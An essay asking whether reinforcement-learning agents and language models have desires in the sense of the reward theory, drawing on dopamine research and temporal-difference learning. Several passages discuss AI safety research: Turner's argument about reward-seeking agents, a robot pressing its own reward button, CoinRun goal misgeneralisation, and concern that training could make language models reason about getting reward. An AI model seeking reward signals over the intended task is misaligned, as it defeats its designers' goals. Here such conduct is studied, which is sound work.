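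On Pober's revised reward theory, to desire P is to expect, through the reward system, that P will be rewarding. This includes Homer's expectation about frog legs, which showed in his watering mouth, but excludes expectations that are only beliefs, such as Marge's belief that she would hate them. The standing desire is the arrangement by which signs of P set off a learning signal, so a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is on the way. The monkey need not desire the sign itself. If a light signals juice, the monkey's response to the light is evidence that it wants juice.

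The two theories agree about most things that a creature has met before. They differ over things that it would like but knows nothing about, and over things that it wrongly expects to like. Intuition doesn't always support Pober in these cases. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that his children become grumpy rather than hungry after missing a meal, and are shocked at the first bite to find how much they were craving food. By this description, they craved food before they took the bite. If their reward systems had not predicted any reward from eating, the revised theory would imply that they didn't yet want to eat. Pober could reply that the prediction was there and the children failed to notice it. But then both theories rely on states that people don't know they have, which makes Marge's case much less persuasive.

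### Acting before the reward arrives

Pober's main argument for the theory concerns timing rather than these cases. A desire's most typical effect is to make someone try to get something, and trying comes before getting. The brain's prediction of reward changes as soon as a sign of the reward appears, which is early enough to cause the action, while its record of received reward changes only when the reward arrives. An occurrent desire must therefore be activity in the predicting part of the system.

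Arpaly and Schroeder were defining standing desires, so they could accept all this and deny that it affects their theory. Pober answers with the analogy of a light bulb, on which an occurrent desire is a standing desire switched on. If the occurrent desire belongs to the part of the system that predicts reward, then so does the standing desire.

That last step is open to doubt. In an actor-critic agent, past rewards shape every prediction and every tendency to act, so r does cause the agent's actions indirectly. A defender of the original theory could say that desires generally work this way, with what a creature finds rewarding training the predictions that then move it. Pober replies that it is odd to pass over the state that moves the creature and call an earlier cause the desire. Which of them is right depends on how closely a desire has to be tied to the actions it explains, and the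 timing of the signals does not settle that.

The desire could also be either the level of the prediction or a change in it. Pober counts a change in the signal, such as the burst when a cue appears, as activity. In the juice example, the well-trained animal's prediction jumps from 0 to 1 when the tone begins and stays at 1 until the juice comes. The jump is just δ at the tone. If the occurrent desire were the jump, it would end almost at once, and the animal would want nothing while it waited. The desire is more plausibly the level of the prediction, which stays high throughout the wait.

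The choice between the theories affects how much to blame an addict. Arpaly and Schroeder's reply about cravings relied on the finding that an addict's reward system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Ordinary learning would correct this after enough disappointing doses. But if the drug itself adds a fixed amount d to the prediction error at every dose, the prediction V stops rising only when r + d − V = 0, where r is the reward delivered. V then stays at r + d, exceeding the reward by d however many doses follow.

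On the original theory, the addict's desire corresponds to r, and d is an extra force caused by a malfunction. Arpaly and Schroeder think that people deserve blame only for what their desires reveal about them, so the extra force partly excuses the addict. On the revised theory, the desire corresponds to r + d, so the extra force is part of the desire and no longer excuses the addict. Pober accepts this and allows that there may be other grounds for leniency. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who suspected that a craving is just a very strong desire, should find the revised theory congenial on this point. Pober's reading of the neuroscience is contestable, because the finding comes from Berridge and Robinson, who do not think that the structures in question compute expected and received reward.

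### Whether a desire can be false

Arpaly and Schroeder considered placing desires in the part of the system that makes predictions, but rejected the idea. A prediction is false if the world turns out otherwise, whereas desires, they write, are "neither true nor false". Someone who wants sunshine and gets rain has an unsatisfied desire but hasn't made a mistake. Received reward is a better candidate in this respect because, on their view, it cannot be wrong either.

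Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief should change if it doesn't match the world, whereas the world should change if it doesn't match a desire. As Lauria and Deonna put the standard view, it would be wrong to give up a desire merely because it is frustrated.

Pober's reply uses a distinction from Bence Nanay's book *Mental Imagery* (2023) between intrinsic direction of fit, which concerns how a representation relates to what it represents, and extrinsic direction of fit, which concerns what the representation is for. Suppose someone both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The two states have the same content, and the same weather would make that content true. If the morning is overcast, the person should drop the belief. Given the desire, they should use a weather machine if they have one, and otherwise feel disappointed.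 The two states differ in what the person should do with them, so a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as the person does not treat it as a predictive belief. Schroeder's own claim that desires and beliefs get their content from the same capacities for representation helps Pober.

The reply works for desires in general, but it fits the reward system less well, because the reward system's predictions do function as predictive beliefs. When Homer's chocolate bar disappoints him, his prediction falls. The critic in an artificial agent likewise revises V at every step, while the actor uses the same error to change what the agent does, and thereby the world. V therefore plays the roles of both belief and desire, and the formulas contain one update for each.

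Some philosophers would accept this result. Alex Gregory argues that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do, and has both directions of fit. An argument by David Lewis, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, poses a problem for views of this kind. Lewis showed that standard decision theory becomes inconsistent if a rational person's motivation to bring something about always equals their degree of belief that it is good, because the theory revises beliefs and motivations by different rules. The argument doesn't apply directly to V, which is a prediction of reward and not a judgement of goodness, but it does suggest that a state that follows only the rules for belief can't do everything a desire does.

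### From the dopamine system to the critic

The revised theory suggests that an artificial agent's desires lie in its critic, because the critic predicts reward. Byrnes reaches a similar view without starting from a theory of desire. In *Reward Function Design*, he asks how an AI system that learns roughly as brains do might come to want something its programmers did not intend. An agent that plans ahead has to judge a plan before carrying it out. The reward function cannot do this, because it responds only to what has already happened, so the agent uses its learned critic. Training brings the critic's values closer to the reward function, but the two can differ in situations unlike those in training.

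Byrnes's clearest example is the many people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would score highly on their innate reward function but scores badly on their learned values, which determine what they do. Some people who are already addicted take naltrexone or disulfiram, in effect changing their own reward function to match their values. The original reward theory has trouble with the person who refuses, because it implies that this person, like Marge, desired the drug all along if it would produce a large reward signal. Under the revised theory, someone whose reward system predicts nothing good from the drug does not desire it, which seems right.

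The agents Byrnes has in mind are more sophisticated than the pole balancer, and the difference matters for the timing argument. In the 1983 design, the actor chooses a push using its own weights, without input from the critic. The agent uses the critic's prediction only afterwards, to compute δ. If someone removed the critic from a trained agent, the agent would stop learning but would keep balancing the pole as before. V is active before the action, as Pober requires, but does not cause it. If an occurrent desire must cause action, then the place to look for it is the actor.

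Tan describes a different arrangement, in which the critic estimates the reward of each push and these estimates set the probabilities with which the actor chooses among them. Here, predicted reward does cause the action. Whether the revised theory puts desires in the critic therefore depends on how the critic is connected to the actor, and both arrangements are called "actor-critic".

V also combines how good something would be with how likely it is to come, whereas a desire keeps the two separate. When the experimenter stopped the juice, V(wait) fell from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, although juice was as good as before. People whose job applications fail usually still want a job. Pober's formula concerns whether P is rewarding, not whether P is likely. In Pober's description, the reward system stores a value for each kind of object and combines it with the probability of getting that object.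 This stored value matches a desire better than V does. An agent would have something similar if it learned separately how much reward each event brings and how often the event occurs, but a plain critic learns only the two combined.

### Two agents with the same errors

Two agents can differ in both reward and predicted reward yet compute identical errors and behave identically, which lets us test the three candidates against each other. The idea comes from reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. *Reward Shaping* traces this practice to B. F. Skinner, who trained animals in complex behaviour by leading them through simple steps.

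Extra rewards are risky, because the learner may settle for collecting them and ignore the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and adds to every reward the discounted change in potential:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ works like height on a map. The agent gains extra reward by climbing and loses it by descending, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding reward in this way is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when the designer knows nothing more about the task. Porteus proved a similar result in 1975.

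Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved something stronger about the course of learning. The proof concerns Q-learning, a method that stores a value for each action in each state, and Wiewiora notes that it extends to other temporal-difference methods. For an actor-critic agent it takes only a few lines. Give a second agent the reward r′, and let its critic start with V′ = V − Φ, where V is the first critic's table of values. The second agent's error is then

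δ′ = r′ + γV′(s′) − V′(s)
= r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′) − V(s) + Φ(s)
= r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

Both critics then add the same amount, αδ, to the entry for the same state, so their entries still differ by Φ(s) and the errors match again on the next step. The actors start with the same θ and receive the same δ, so their action probabilities always match.

The result requires Φ to be 0 in the terminal state, because that state's value is fixed at 0. It also requires a table with a separate entry for each state. In a neural network, changing one state's value also changes the values of other states, and the network may not be able to represent V − Φ. Subtracting Φ(s) from the network's output as a fixed offset restores the match, because the offset does not affect how the weights change.

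Suppose that in the juice example the juice comes only if the agent presses a lever during the tone, and the trial ends at once if it doesn't press. Let γ = 1, and let Φ be 1 during the tone and the wait and 0 otherwise. The "juice agent" has the original rewards and the "tone agent" has the altered ones.

| | Juice agent | Tone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as the tone begins | 0 | 1 |
| Reward when the juice comes | 1 | 0 |
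| Reward when a trial ends without juice | 0 | −1 |
| V(tone) and V(wait) before training | 0 | −1 |
| V(tone) and V(wait) after long training | 1 | 0 |
| δ as the tone begins, after long training | 1 | 1 |
| δ when the juice comes, after long training | 0 | 0 |
| δ when expected juice fails to come | −1 | −1 |

The two agents learn to press the lever at the same rate and keep pressing it however long we observe them. But if desire depends on received reward, the juice agent desires juice, while the tone agent desires the tone, which brings it a reward of 1 whatever follows. On this view, the tone agent is also averse to trials that end without juice, and it presses the lever to avoid the penalty they bring.

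Under the revised theory, the trained juice agent desires juice because it predicts a reward of 1 whenever it hears the tone. The trained tone agent presses just as reliably but desires nothing, because it never predicts any reward. It predicts none because Φ equals the juice agent's final values, so the tone agent's rewards are the juice agent's errors after training. For any trained agent with a table of values, using its final values as Φ produces a twin that behaves identically and, once trained, predicts a reward of zero in every state.

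Pober could reply that the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between predictions matter. During the tone, the juice agent predicts 1 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't, while the tone agent predicts 0 and −1, so the difference is 1 for both. Wiewiora's proof that behaviour stays the same relies on the fact that almost all policies used with Q-learning depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state. But such a difference amounts to a preference for pressing over not pressing. It doesn't establish whether the agent wants juice, and relying on it brings the reward theory close to the motivational view it was supposed to replace.

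If agents desired whatever triggered their temporal-difference error (δ), these two agents would have the same desires. That is an attractive result, because they behave and learn in the same way. But the view would still imply that both agents want the juice before training and the tone afterwards, since the error moves from one to the other.

The pair also raises a doubt about the dispute over truth and falsity. Wiewiora concluded from the proof that, where a table of states is available, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and add Φ to the learner's initial values instead. The same numbers can therefore be supplied as reward, which on Arpaly and Schroeder's view cannot be wrong, or as an initial guess, which can. Since learning and behaviour are the same either way, it is hard to see why the difference between reward and initial guess should matter so much.

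The two pole balancers in the previous section, one penalised for failing and the other rewarded for every step, are another such pair, so an ordinary change in how a programmer writes the reward is enough to produce the puzzle. When γ = 0.95, multiplying the first agent's rewards by 19 and using a potential of −20 for every state in which the pole is still up gives exactly the second agent's rewards.

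Defenders of the original theory can reply that the difference in reward would show up in behavior if someone altered the agents. Suppose that pressing the lever reduces each agent's reward by 0.7. With γ = 1, both still press: the juice agent nets 0.3 instead of 0, and the tone agent loses 0.7 instead of 1. Now suppose that γ is lowered to 0.5, so that both agents discount later rewards more, and that they learn again with the same rewards. The juice comes one step after the press, so it is now worth only 0.5 at the moment of pressing, and the juice agent stops. The tone agent's penalty for not pressing would come immediately, so it still presses. The juice agent was working for something later and the tone agent to avoid something now, and we might well want a theory of desire to capture that difference.

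Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behaviour face the same ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which extends the 1999 result, notes that combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce it. The ambiguity is relevant to Arpaly and Schroeder's test for a natural kind, which was whether the kind is useful to scientists. In a single fixed task, knowing r as well as δ does not help predict what these agents will do, but it is useful to someone who intends to change them.

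## The view that a training signal is not a motive

The three candidates compared so far, r, V and δ, are all parts of the process that trains an agent. Desires are supposed to move whoever has them, but in the standard design most of this process runs between one action and the next. A critic of the reward theory can therefore object that δ shapes an agent without being anything the agent wants or is moved by.

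### What the error changes, and when

The 1983 pole balancer can compute the error δ only after a push, when it has the new state and the reward. It then uses δ to adjust its weights and discards the error, so δ can affect later pushes only through those weights.

After one press with δ = +1, the only trace of the error in the lever-pressing agent from the first section is a higher θ, 0.5 instead of 0. If a programmer had set θ to 0.5 directly, the agent would press just as often without ever having computed an error. On this view, the error changes how the agent acts without being a motive for acting, just as surgery can change how a patient walks without being one of the patient's reasons for walking.

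PPO has a longer delay between the action and the error. It collects a whole batch of attempts with fixed weights, then computes the errors and updates the weights. In one of the simulated robot runs by Wei and colleagues, the agent took about 13 million actions before an error from any of them changed its weights. Developers usually release a language model without its critic and with its weights frozen, so the released model doesn't compute the training error.

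### Turner's argument and a hundred dogs

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used this fact to argue against the common assumption that reinforcement learning will make capable agents pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, such an agent would choose the reward signal for eating pizza over eating the pizza itself.

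Turner's main example is a person who goes for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thoughts that the shop is nearby, that seeing friends will be fun, and that the till is the place to take out a wallet. Few people think about their reward circuitry in a pizza shop, so there is usually no thought about reward to strengthen. Someone who did go in thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that a person could become a reward optimizer this way, but thinks it is unusual.

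The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens routines such as grabbing whatever looks like trash. According to Turner, even if the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to press it. Pressing the button would alter the robot's future choices, and its training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to be altered. A robot that cared about trash would even have a reason to avoid the button, because a few presses might make it care about buttons. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which makes it less tempting to assume that an agent must want reward.

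Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but this doesn't show that they aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it.

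Theorems also guarantee that some learning methods end in a policy with the most reward possible, provided the agent keeps trying everything. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, and cocaine on the far side of the world were rewarding enough, everyone would eventually travel there to take it. People don't try everything, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

A post from later in 2022, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates the argument with dogs. It compares reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest, rather than to the usual example of giving a dog a biscuit whenever it sits. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although no dog has ever had a biscuit. The post applies this to a result by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin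 that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. This is easy to explain if reward only selects among behaviours, since running right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, but it is puzzling if one assumes that the agent wanted the coin.

The breeding comparison exaggerates the difference between a model and a dog. Breeding replaces the animals, while training repeatedly adjusts a single network, much as it adjusts a single dog's brain. A dog also doesn't perceive its own dopamine signal or the changes in its synapses. It perceives the biscuit, and the CoinRun agent likewise has the coin on its screen. The agent's policy never receives the number r, and the dog doesn't experience the corresponding quantity either. One remaining difference is that something in the dog's brain registers the biscuit as good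 while the dog eats, whereas under PPO nothing similar needs to happen in the agent until the batch is complete.

In a note added in 2023, Turner also limited the argument to methods such as PPO that learn a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. A program that searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest predicted value does use something learned from past reward when it chooses, but it uses V, not r or δ.

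Language models are a harder case for Turner than the robot, because a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore produce reasoning about reward, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Turner says that the post does not analyse this case, but mentions a reason for concern. When the tasks are varied, training strengthens each specific skill only in its own task, but it could strengthen reasoning about reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026), a blog post, explores this idea in a toy mathematical model, where reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided that the training tasks are diverse enough.

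None of this refutes the reward theory of desire, which never implied that anyone desires reward signals. Juan, the dancer, wants his partner's approval and may never have heard of dopamine. Turner and Schroeder can agree about that, but they disagree about what determines the things an agent cares about. Turner thinks it is the tendencies that past rewards have built, while Schroeder thinks it is whatever would drive the learning signal now, which in CoinRun is still the coin. A reward theorist could say that the agent desires the coin and has a bad habit of running right.

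### An agent that has stopped learning

This difference matters most after learning stops. A programmer can switch off learning in a trained pole balancer in several ways, and the pole stays up in all of them.

The mildest way to stop δ from causing learning is to set the learning rates α and β to 0. The agent still computes δ at every step but doesn't use it. Schroeder's theory can still attribute desires to this agent, because whatever makes something a reward for it is unchanged and δ is still the kind of signal that normally causes learning. Similarly, a drug that prevented a person's synapses from changing for an afternoon would presumably not stop the person from wanting lunch.

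Suppose instead that the programmer cuts off the reward r. The critic still makes predictions, but the agent can't compute the temporal-difference error δ. Pober compares a standing desire to a light bulb wired to a switch. Cutting off r is like cutting the wire, and it is unclear whether the bulb still counts as wired to the switch.

The most drastic way to stop the agent's learning is to delete the critic and the reward code and keep only the actor, which is roughly what happens when a company releases a language model. The original reward theory implies that the agent then loses its desires, although it acts exactly as before. Pober's revised theory implies the same, because nothing in the agent predicts reward any more. But the revised theory implies that an agent like Tan's, which chooses by comparing predicted rewards, still has desires after its learning stops, because it needs those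 predictions to act and so keeps them.

If a disposition requires an ability, as Tan argued about the Weather Watchers, then the released agent is not disposed to learn, even though its developers might resume training, because a released copy of a model can't connect itself to a training server.

A defender of the theory might accept that the frozen agent has no desires and say that it has only habits. Arpaly and Schroeder already attribute part of an addict's behaviour to habit, and the description suits a pole balancer well enough. It suits a language-model agent less well if the agent, with its weights fixed, gets round an obstacle in a way it has never used before. We usually explain that sort of flexibility by saying what someone wants. If such an agent has no desires under the theory, then desires in the theory's sense no longer explain the behaviour that we normally use the word to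 explain.

### Taking dopamine away

Dopamine affects behaviour as well as learning, so nobody can do to an animal what the programmer does to the pole balancer. Berke (2018) reviews the evidence in *What does dopamine mean?*. In the 1970s, researchers learned to destroy dopamine pathways selectively, and the rats they treated moved far less. The rats could still swim when put in cold water. Similarly, human patients who have lost most voluntary movement, for instance through advanced Parkinson's disease, sometimes get up and run when a fire alarm sounds. The rats also ate food that the experimenters put in their mouths and showed signs of enjoying it, but they would not make an effort to get it.

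Later experiments offered animals a choice between a better reward that took effort and a lesser one that took little. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes a standard design in which a rat can press a lever repeatedly for a food it prefers or eat ordinary chow that is freely available. When researchers deplete dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, or block its receptors there, rats shift from the lever to the chow. In another design, a rat in a T-shaped maze must climb a barrier to reach the arm with the larger reward. With less dopamine, it chooses that arm less often, although it can still tell the rewards apart and still wants food. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) reports a control by the neuroscientist John Salamone, which found that changing dopamine function doesn't alter which food the animals prefer when both are free.

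Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) distinguished looking for food from collecting it in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*. They used Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which rats learn that a cue signals food and learn separately that pressing a lever produces it. The rats are then tested to see whether the cue makes them press more, even though the cue and the lever were never presented together during training. The study found that the cue's effect on seeking depends on dopamine projections from the midbrain, but retrieving the reward does not.

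The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain results like these with the concept of incentive salience. This is the pull that a cue or a reward exerts on behaviour, such as the smell of a bakery drawing a passer-by inside. They distinguish it from the pleasure of eating and from learning that the smell predicts bread. A simple version of the idea multiplies the learned value of a cue by a factor κ that depends on the animal's present state, including its dopamine:

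pull = κ × V(cue)

If V is 1 and κ falls from 1 to 0.2, the pull immediately drops to a fifth of its previous strength, even though what the animal has learned hasn't changed and the food tastes as good as before.

Salamone's control counts against the simplest form of this account. If dopamine made preferred food more attractive, changing dopamine should also affect the choice between two free foods. Berke thinks dopamine provides an estimate of whether it is worth using a limited resource such as energy, attention or time. This fits the control better because eating free food uses almost none of these resources. On either account, dopamine affects what the animal does now, unlike δ in the pole balancer.

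The lesion experiments do not establish this on their own. Berke notes that an animal without dopamine might behave as if it were constantly getting a negative error. If δ were stuck at −0.5, ordinary learning would make the lever-pressing agent press a little less after every press until it nearly stopped. Some effects of dopamine-blocking drugs do build up gradually in this way.

Experiments that briefly stimulate dopamine cells are more informative. Berke's group used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light, to activate dopamine cells in rats working for uncertain rewards. The stimulation made the rats more likely to start work, as if they expected more reward. Other groups found that stimulating dopamine cells makes movement more likely, and Berke reports that such effects appear within a couple of hundred milliseconds. This is before the animal has performed the action,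 so the dopamine can't be working by reinforcing it. In natural bursts of dopamine activity, a larger response to a cue also predicts a faster reaction on the same trial.

### One chemical with two jobs

Many researchers used to attribute learning to fast bursts of dopamine and motivation to slow changes in its level. Berke's group tested this by measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats with two methods, one that takes a sample every minute and one that detects changes over about a tenth of a second. They found no separate slow signal. Dopamine rose as the rats worked through the steps towards a reward, peaked as they got it and fell quickly while they ate.

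That pattern resembles V more than δ. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the value is 0.81 three steps before the reward, 0.9 two steps before it and 1 on the last step, while the errors in between are 0 once the agent has learned the task. The firing of dopamine cells still resembles a prediction error. Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues, in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, compared this firing with dopamine release. Cues that signalled a reward increased both, but release in the nucleus accumbens also followed the animals' changing expectations when firing did not. They suggest that bursts of firing promote learning, while local control of release drives motivation.

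However, stored values can't be the whole explanation. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), Robke, Arbab and colleagues trained male rats to associate a cue with food, let them eat until they were full, and then presented the cue again. The cue triggered less dopamine release straight away, before the rats could learn that it now led to food they didn't want. A plain critic can't lower a cue's value without that learning, which is why V(tone) in the juice example began to fall only on the second trial without juice. In the rats, either κ had fallen or the brain had recalculated the value from what it knew about the food. Robke and colleagues conclude that dopamine adapts both immediately and through slower learning.

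If dopamine serves both learning and action, the cells that receive it need a way to distinguish a signal to learn from a signal to act. One answer Berke considers is that some processes inside a cell respond to the level of dopamine and others to rapid changes in it. When no reward arrives and γ is close to 1, δ is approximately V(s′) − V(s), the change in value from one moment to the next. A chemical whose level followed V would therefore carry δ in its fluctuations. But Berke finds this redundant, since the firing of dopamine cells already provides an error signal.

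The second answer is that a switch controls when dopamine produces learning. Some acetylcholine-releasing cells in the striatum stop firing for about 150 milliseconds when a surprising cue appears. Dopamine might produce learning only during these pauses and affect current behaviour the rest of the time. Berke called this suggestion speculative, and later work involving Berke has complicated it. Mohebi, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation*, support a role for these cells in motivation. But Duhne, Mohebi and colleagues, in *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors*, report that the pauses do not line up with reward prediction errors as the switch would require.

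However the brain manages it, an artificial agent could easily use one signal for both purposes. In the lever-pressing agent, a programmer could add the latest error, weighted by κ, to the θ that sets the probability of pressing:

probability of pressing = 1/(1 + e^−(θ + κδ))

An agent with θ = 0 normally presses half the time. When κ is above 0, the error δ also affects this choice directly. If κ = 1 and a tone produces an error of 1, the probability of pressing rises to 0.73 as soon as the tone begins, before any weight has changed. Setting κ back to 0 removes this increase without changing the learning rule. The objection that δ is not a motive therefore depends on the line of the standard program that selects actions without using δ. The objection holds for the pole balancer and for PPO, but not for every agent that computes a temporal-difference error.

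Dopamine's two roles also weaken Schroeder's argument from a common cause. If dopamine moves the animal directly as well as driving learning, there is no special reason to treat learning as the dopamine system's essential function.

### Error signals in frozen language models

A released language model doesn't compute the error that trained it, but it may compute a similar one. Language models can get better at a task within a single prompt while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) showed one way this could work in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to estimate the values of states. The networks learned to carry out temporal-difference learning while processing their input, without changing their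 weights.

Wang and colleagues trained their networks on tasks that call for such a method. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the same thing in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict the next word. In their first task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to get a reward that depended on both choices. Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, and the choices in the first seven were random. The prompt gave the rewards as numbers and included an instruction to maximise them.

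Llama often found the best choices. A simulated learner that used temporal-difference errors matched Llama's choices better than one that used only the next reward, with misfit scores of 2,729 and 2,864 (lower is better). A model that repeated earlier choices did far worse, at 5,745. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler features. In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, they found a feature whose activity correlated with the simulated learner's temporal-difference error at 0.58. The feature's activity jumped when a reward or a transition was surprising.

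Setting this feature to zero made Llama earn significantly less and made its choices less like those of the simulated learner. Removing the feature in that layer that correlated least with the error did not make the choices less like the learner's. This control is fairly weak, because such a feature may hardly be active during the task. Still, the result suggests that a signal resembling δ contributes to the current choices of a network whose weights are fixed. The reward came from outside, but only as text that the model read. Llama's representation of that text could be wrong, so the representation comes closer than the pole balancer's r to what Schroeder's definition requires. However, the "desire" would last only as long as the prompt, and a prompt that asked for the lowest score would presumably make Llama avoid the same numbers.

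The second task shows why such a feature is poor evidence of a desire. Llama was given records of 50 simulated learners navigating a five-by-five grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other move, and had to predict their actions. It again had features that tracked the error, this time with correlations of at least 0.75, and switching off four of them made its predictions worse. But the errors belonged to the learners in the records. Someone watching a friend play poker can likewise track the friend's pleasant and unpleasant surprises without having bet any money.

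The third task had no rewards at all. Llama read a list of places visited on a random walk through a network of 15 and had to predict the next one. Here Demircan and colleagues compared its features with the successor representation, which stores how often each place will follow another, with later visits discounted. A learner can acquire this with the familiar rule by counting visits where it would otherwise count rewards:

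δ = visit + γM(s′) − M(s)

M(s) is the learned prediction of future visits from place s, with one entry for every place. Llama's best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the error in this prediction, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of surprise. Switching that feature off reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Even perfect knowledge of the network would give an accuracy of only about 25 per cent, because each place has about four neighbours and the walk picks among them at random.

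This is a problem for inferring desires from temporal-difference errors. The same formula can predict any quantity that adds up over time, and the error is a reward signal only when that quantity is reward. In the third task, Llama apparently computed such an error about places on a map, and even on the reward theory there is no reason to think it desired any of them.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in several language models. A neuron here is a single number in the model's internal state. To find value neurons, they trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the internal state whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and found that it predicted about as well with less than 1 per cent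 of the neurons.

Xu and colleagues took a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning and set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer, while removing the same number of random neurons left it at about 75 per cent. Recall of facts, which they tested in one layer, hardly changed. This could mean that the model needs an estimate of its own success to reason, but they call the evidence preliminary because the selected neurons overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity, and removing those could do damage whatever they represent. One of their comparison methods, which chose neurons without reference to reward, also reduced accuracy to 48.2 per cent in one layer.

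Xu and colleagues needed a more elaborate procedure to find the dopamine neurons. They divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from the end of each one. They took the share of correct endings as the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the error, δ. They then trained a second probe to predict δ from the model's internal state, using only changes larger than 0.3, and it too needed very few neurons. In the examples they show, one neuron's activity peaks when the model reaches a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

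No reward reached the model while it was solving these problems. The researchers calculated the errors from outside the model, by checking answers that it had not yet given. The neurons carry information about those errors, but the model may not use it. Zeroing value neurons in early layers made the dopamine neurons in later layers worse at predicting δ, which suggests that the two are connected but doesn't show that the model learns from the dopamine neurons or uses them to make choices.

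Xu and colleagues had the model write four versions of each next paragraph, and their program kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Across three models, average accuracy was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program picked among the four at random. The error-like signal thus improved the answers when a program supplied by the researchers acted on it.

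## The view that the reward must be the agent's own

An agent could avoid the last section's complaints about timing by computing the temporal-difference error δ at every step, letting it affect the next choice and never ceasing to learn. Someone could still object to the source of the agent's reward. A positive δ means that things went better than predicted, where "better" just means more of the reward r. If a programmer decided what earns r, then δ measures success by the programmer's standard, and any desire involved would seem to be the programmer's.

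Few authors argue outright that external reward rules out desire. The closest claims are about agency, autonomy or intelligence. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) holds that an algorithm's goals are "always imposed from outside", whereas an organism's primary goal is to keep building and maintaining its own body. It concludes that algorithms are tools for real agents. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) likewise describes the ends of artefacts as "imposed from without". *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) contrasts the external rewards of reinforcement learning with the rewards that animals generate internally, and argues that autonomous agents will need to set their own goals.

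The philosopher Fred Dretske went further in 1993, according to Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about neural networks that learn. Tan never treats the external reward as an obstacle to desire in a machine.

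A reward may be called "external" because something outside the learner computes it, because someone else decided what to reward, or because someone else can change it at will. It can be external in one of these senses but not the others, and the comparison between animals and artificial agents differs for each.

### Where the reward is computed

The 1983 pole balancer gets its reward as a number from code outside it, but an animal receives no such number. According to Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the standard theory treats reward signals as inputs to the agent, whereas organisms have to infer how rewarding something is from what they perceive and then generate the signal themselves.

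How deep this difference goes depends on what we count as the agent. According to Butlin, Barto argued in 2013 that the learner described by the theory is a homunculus, a smaller agent inside the mind. Other parts of the brain supply this learner's reward, so it too is rewarded from outside. A fair comparison would match the pole balancer with this inner learner, or the pole balancer plus its reward code with the whole animal. Butlin adds that on Barto's view an experimenter could produce a high-reward life just by stimulating someone's brain.

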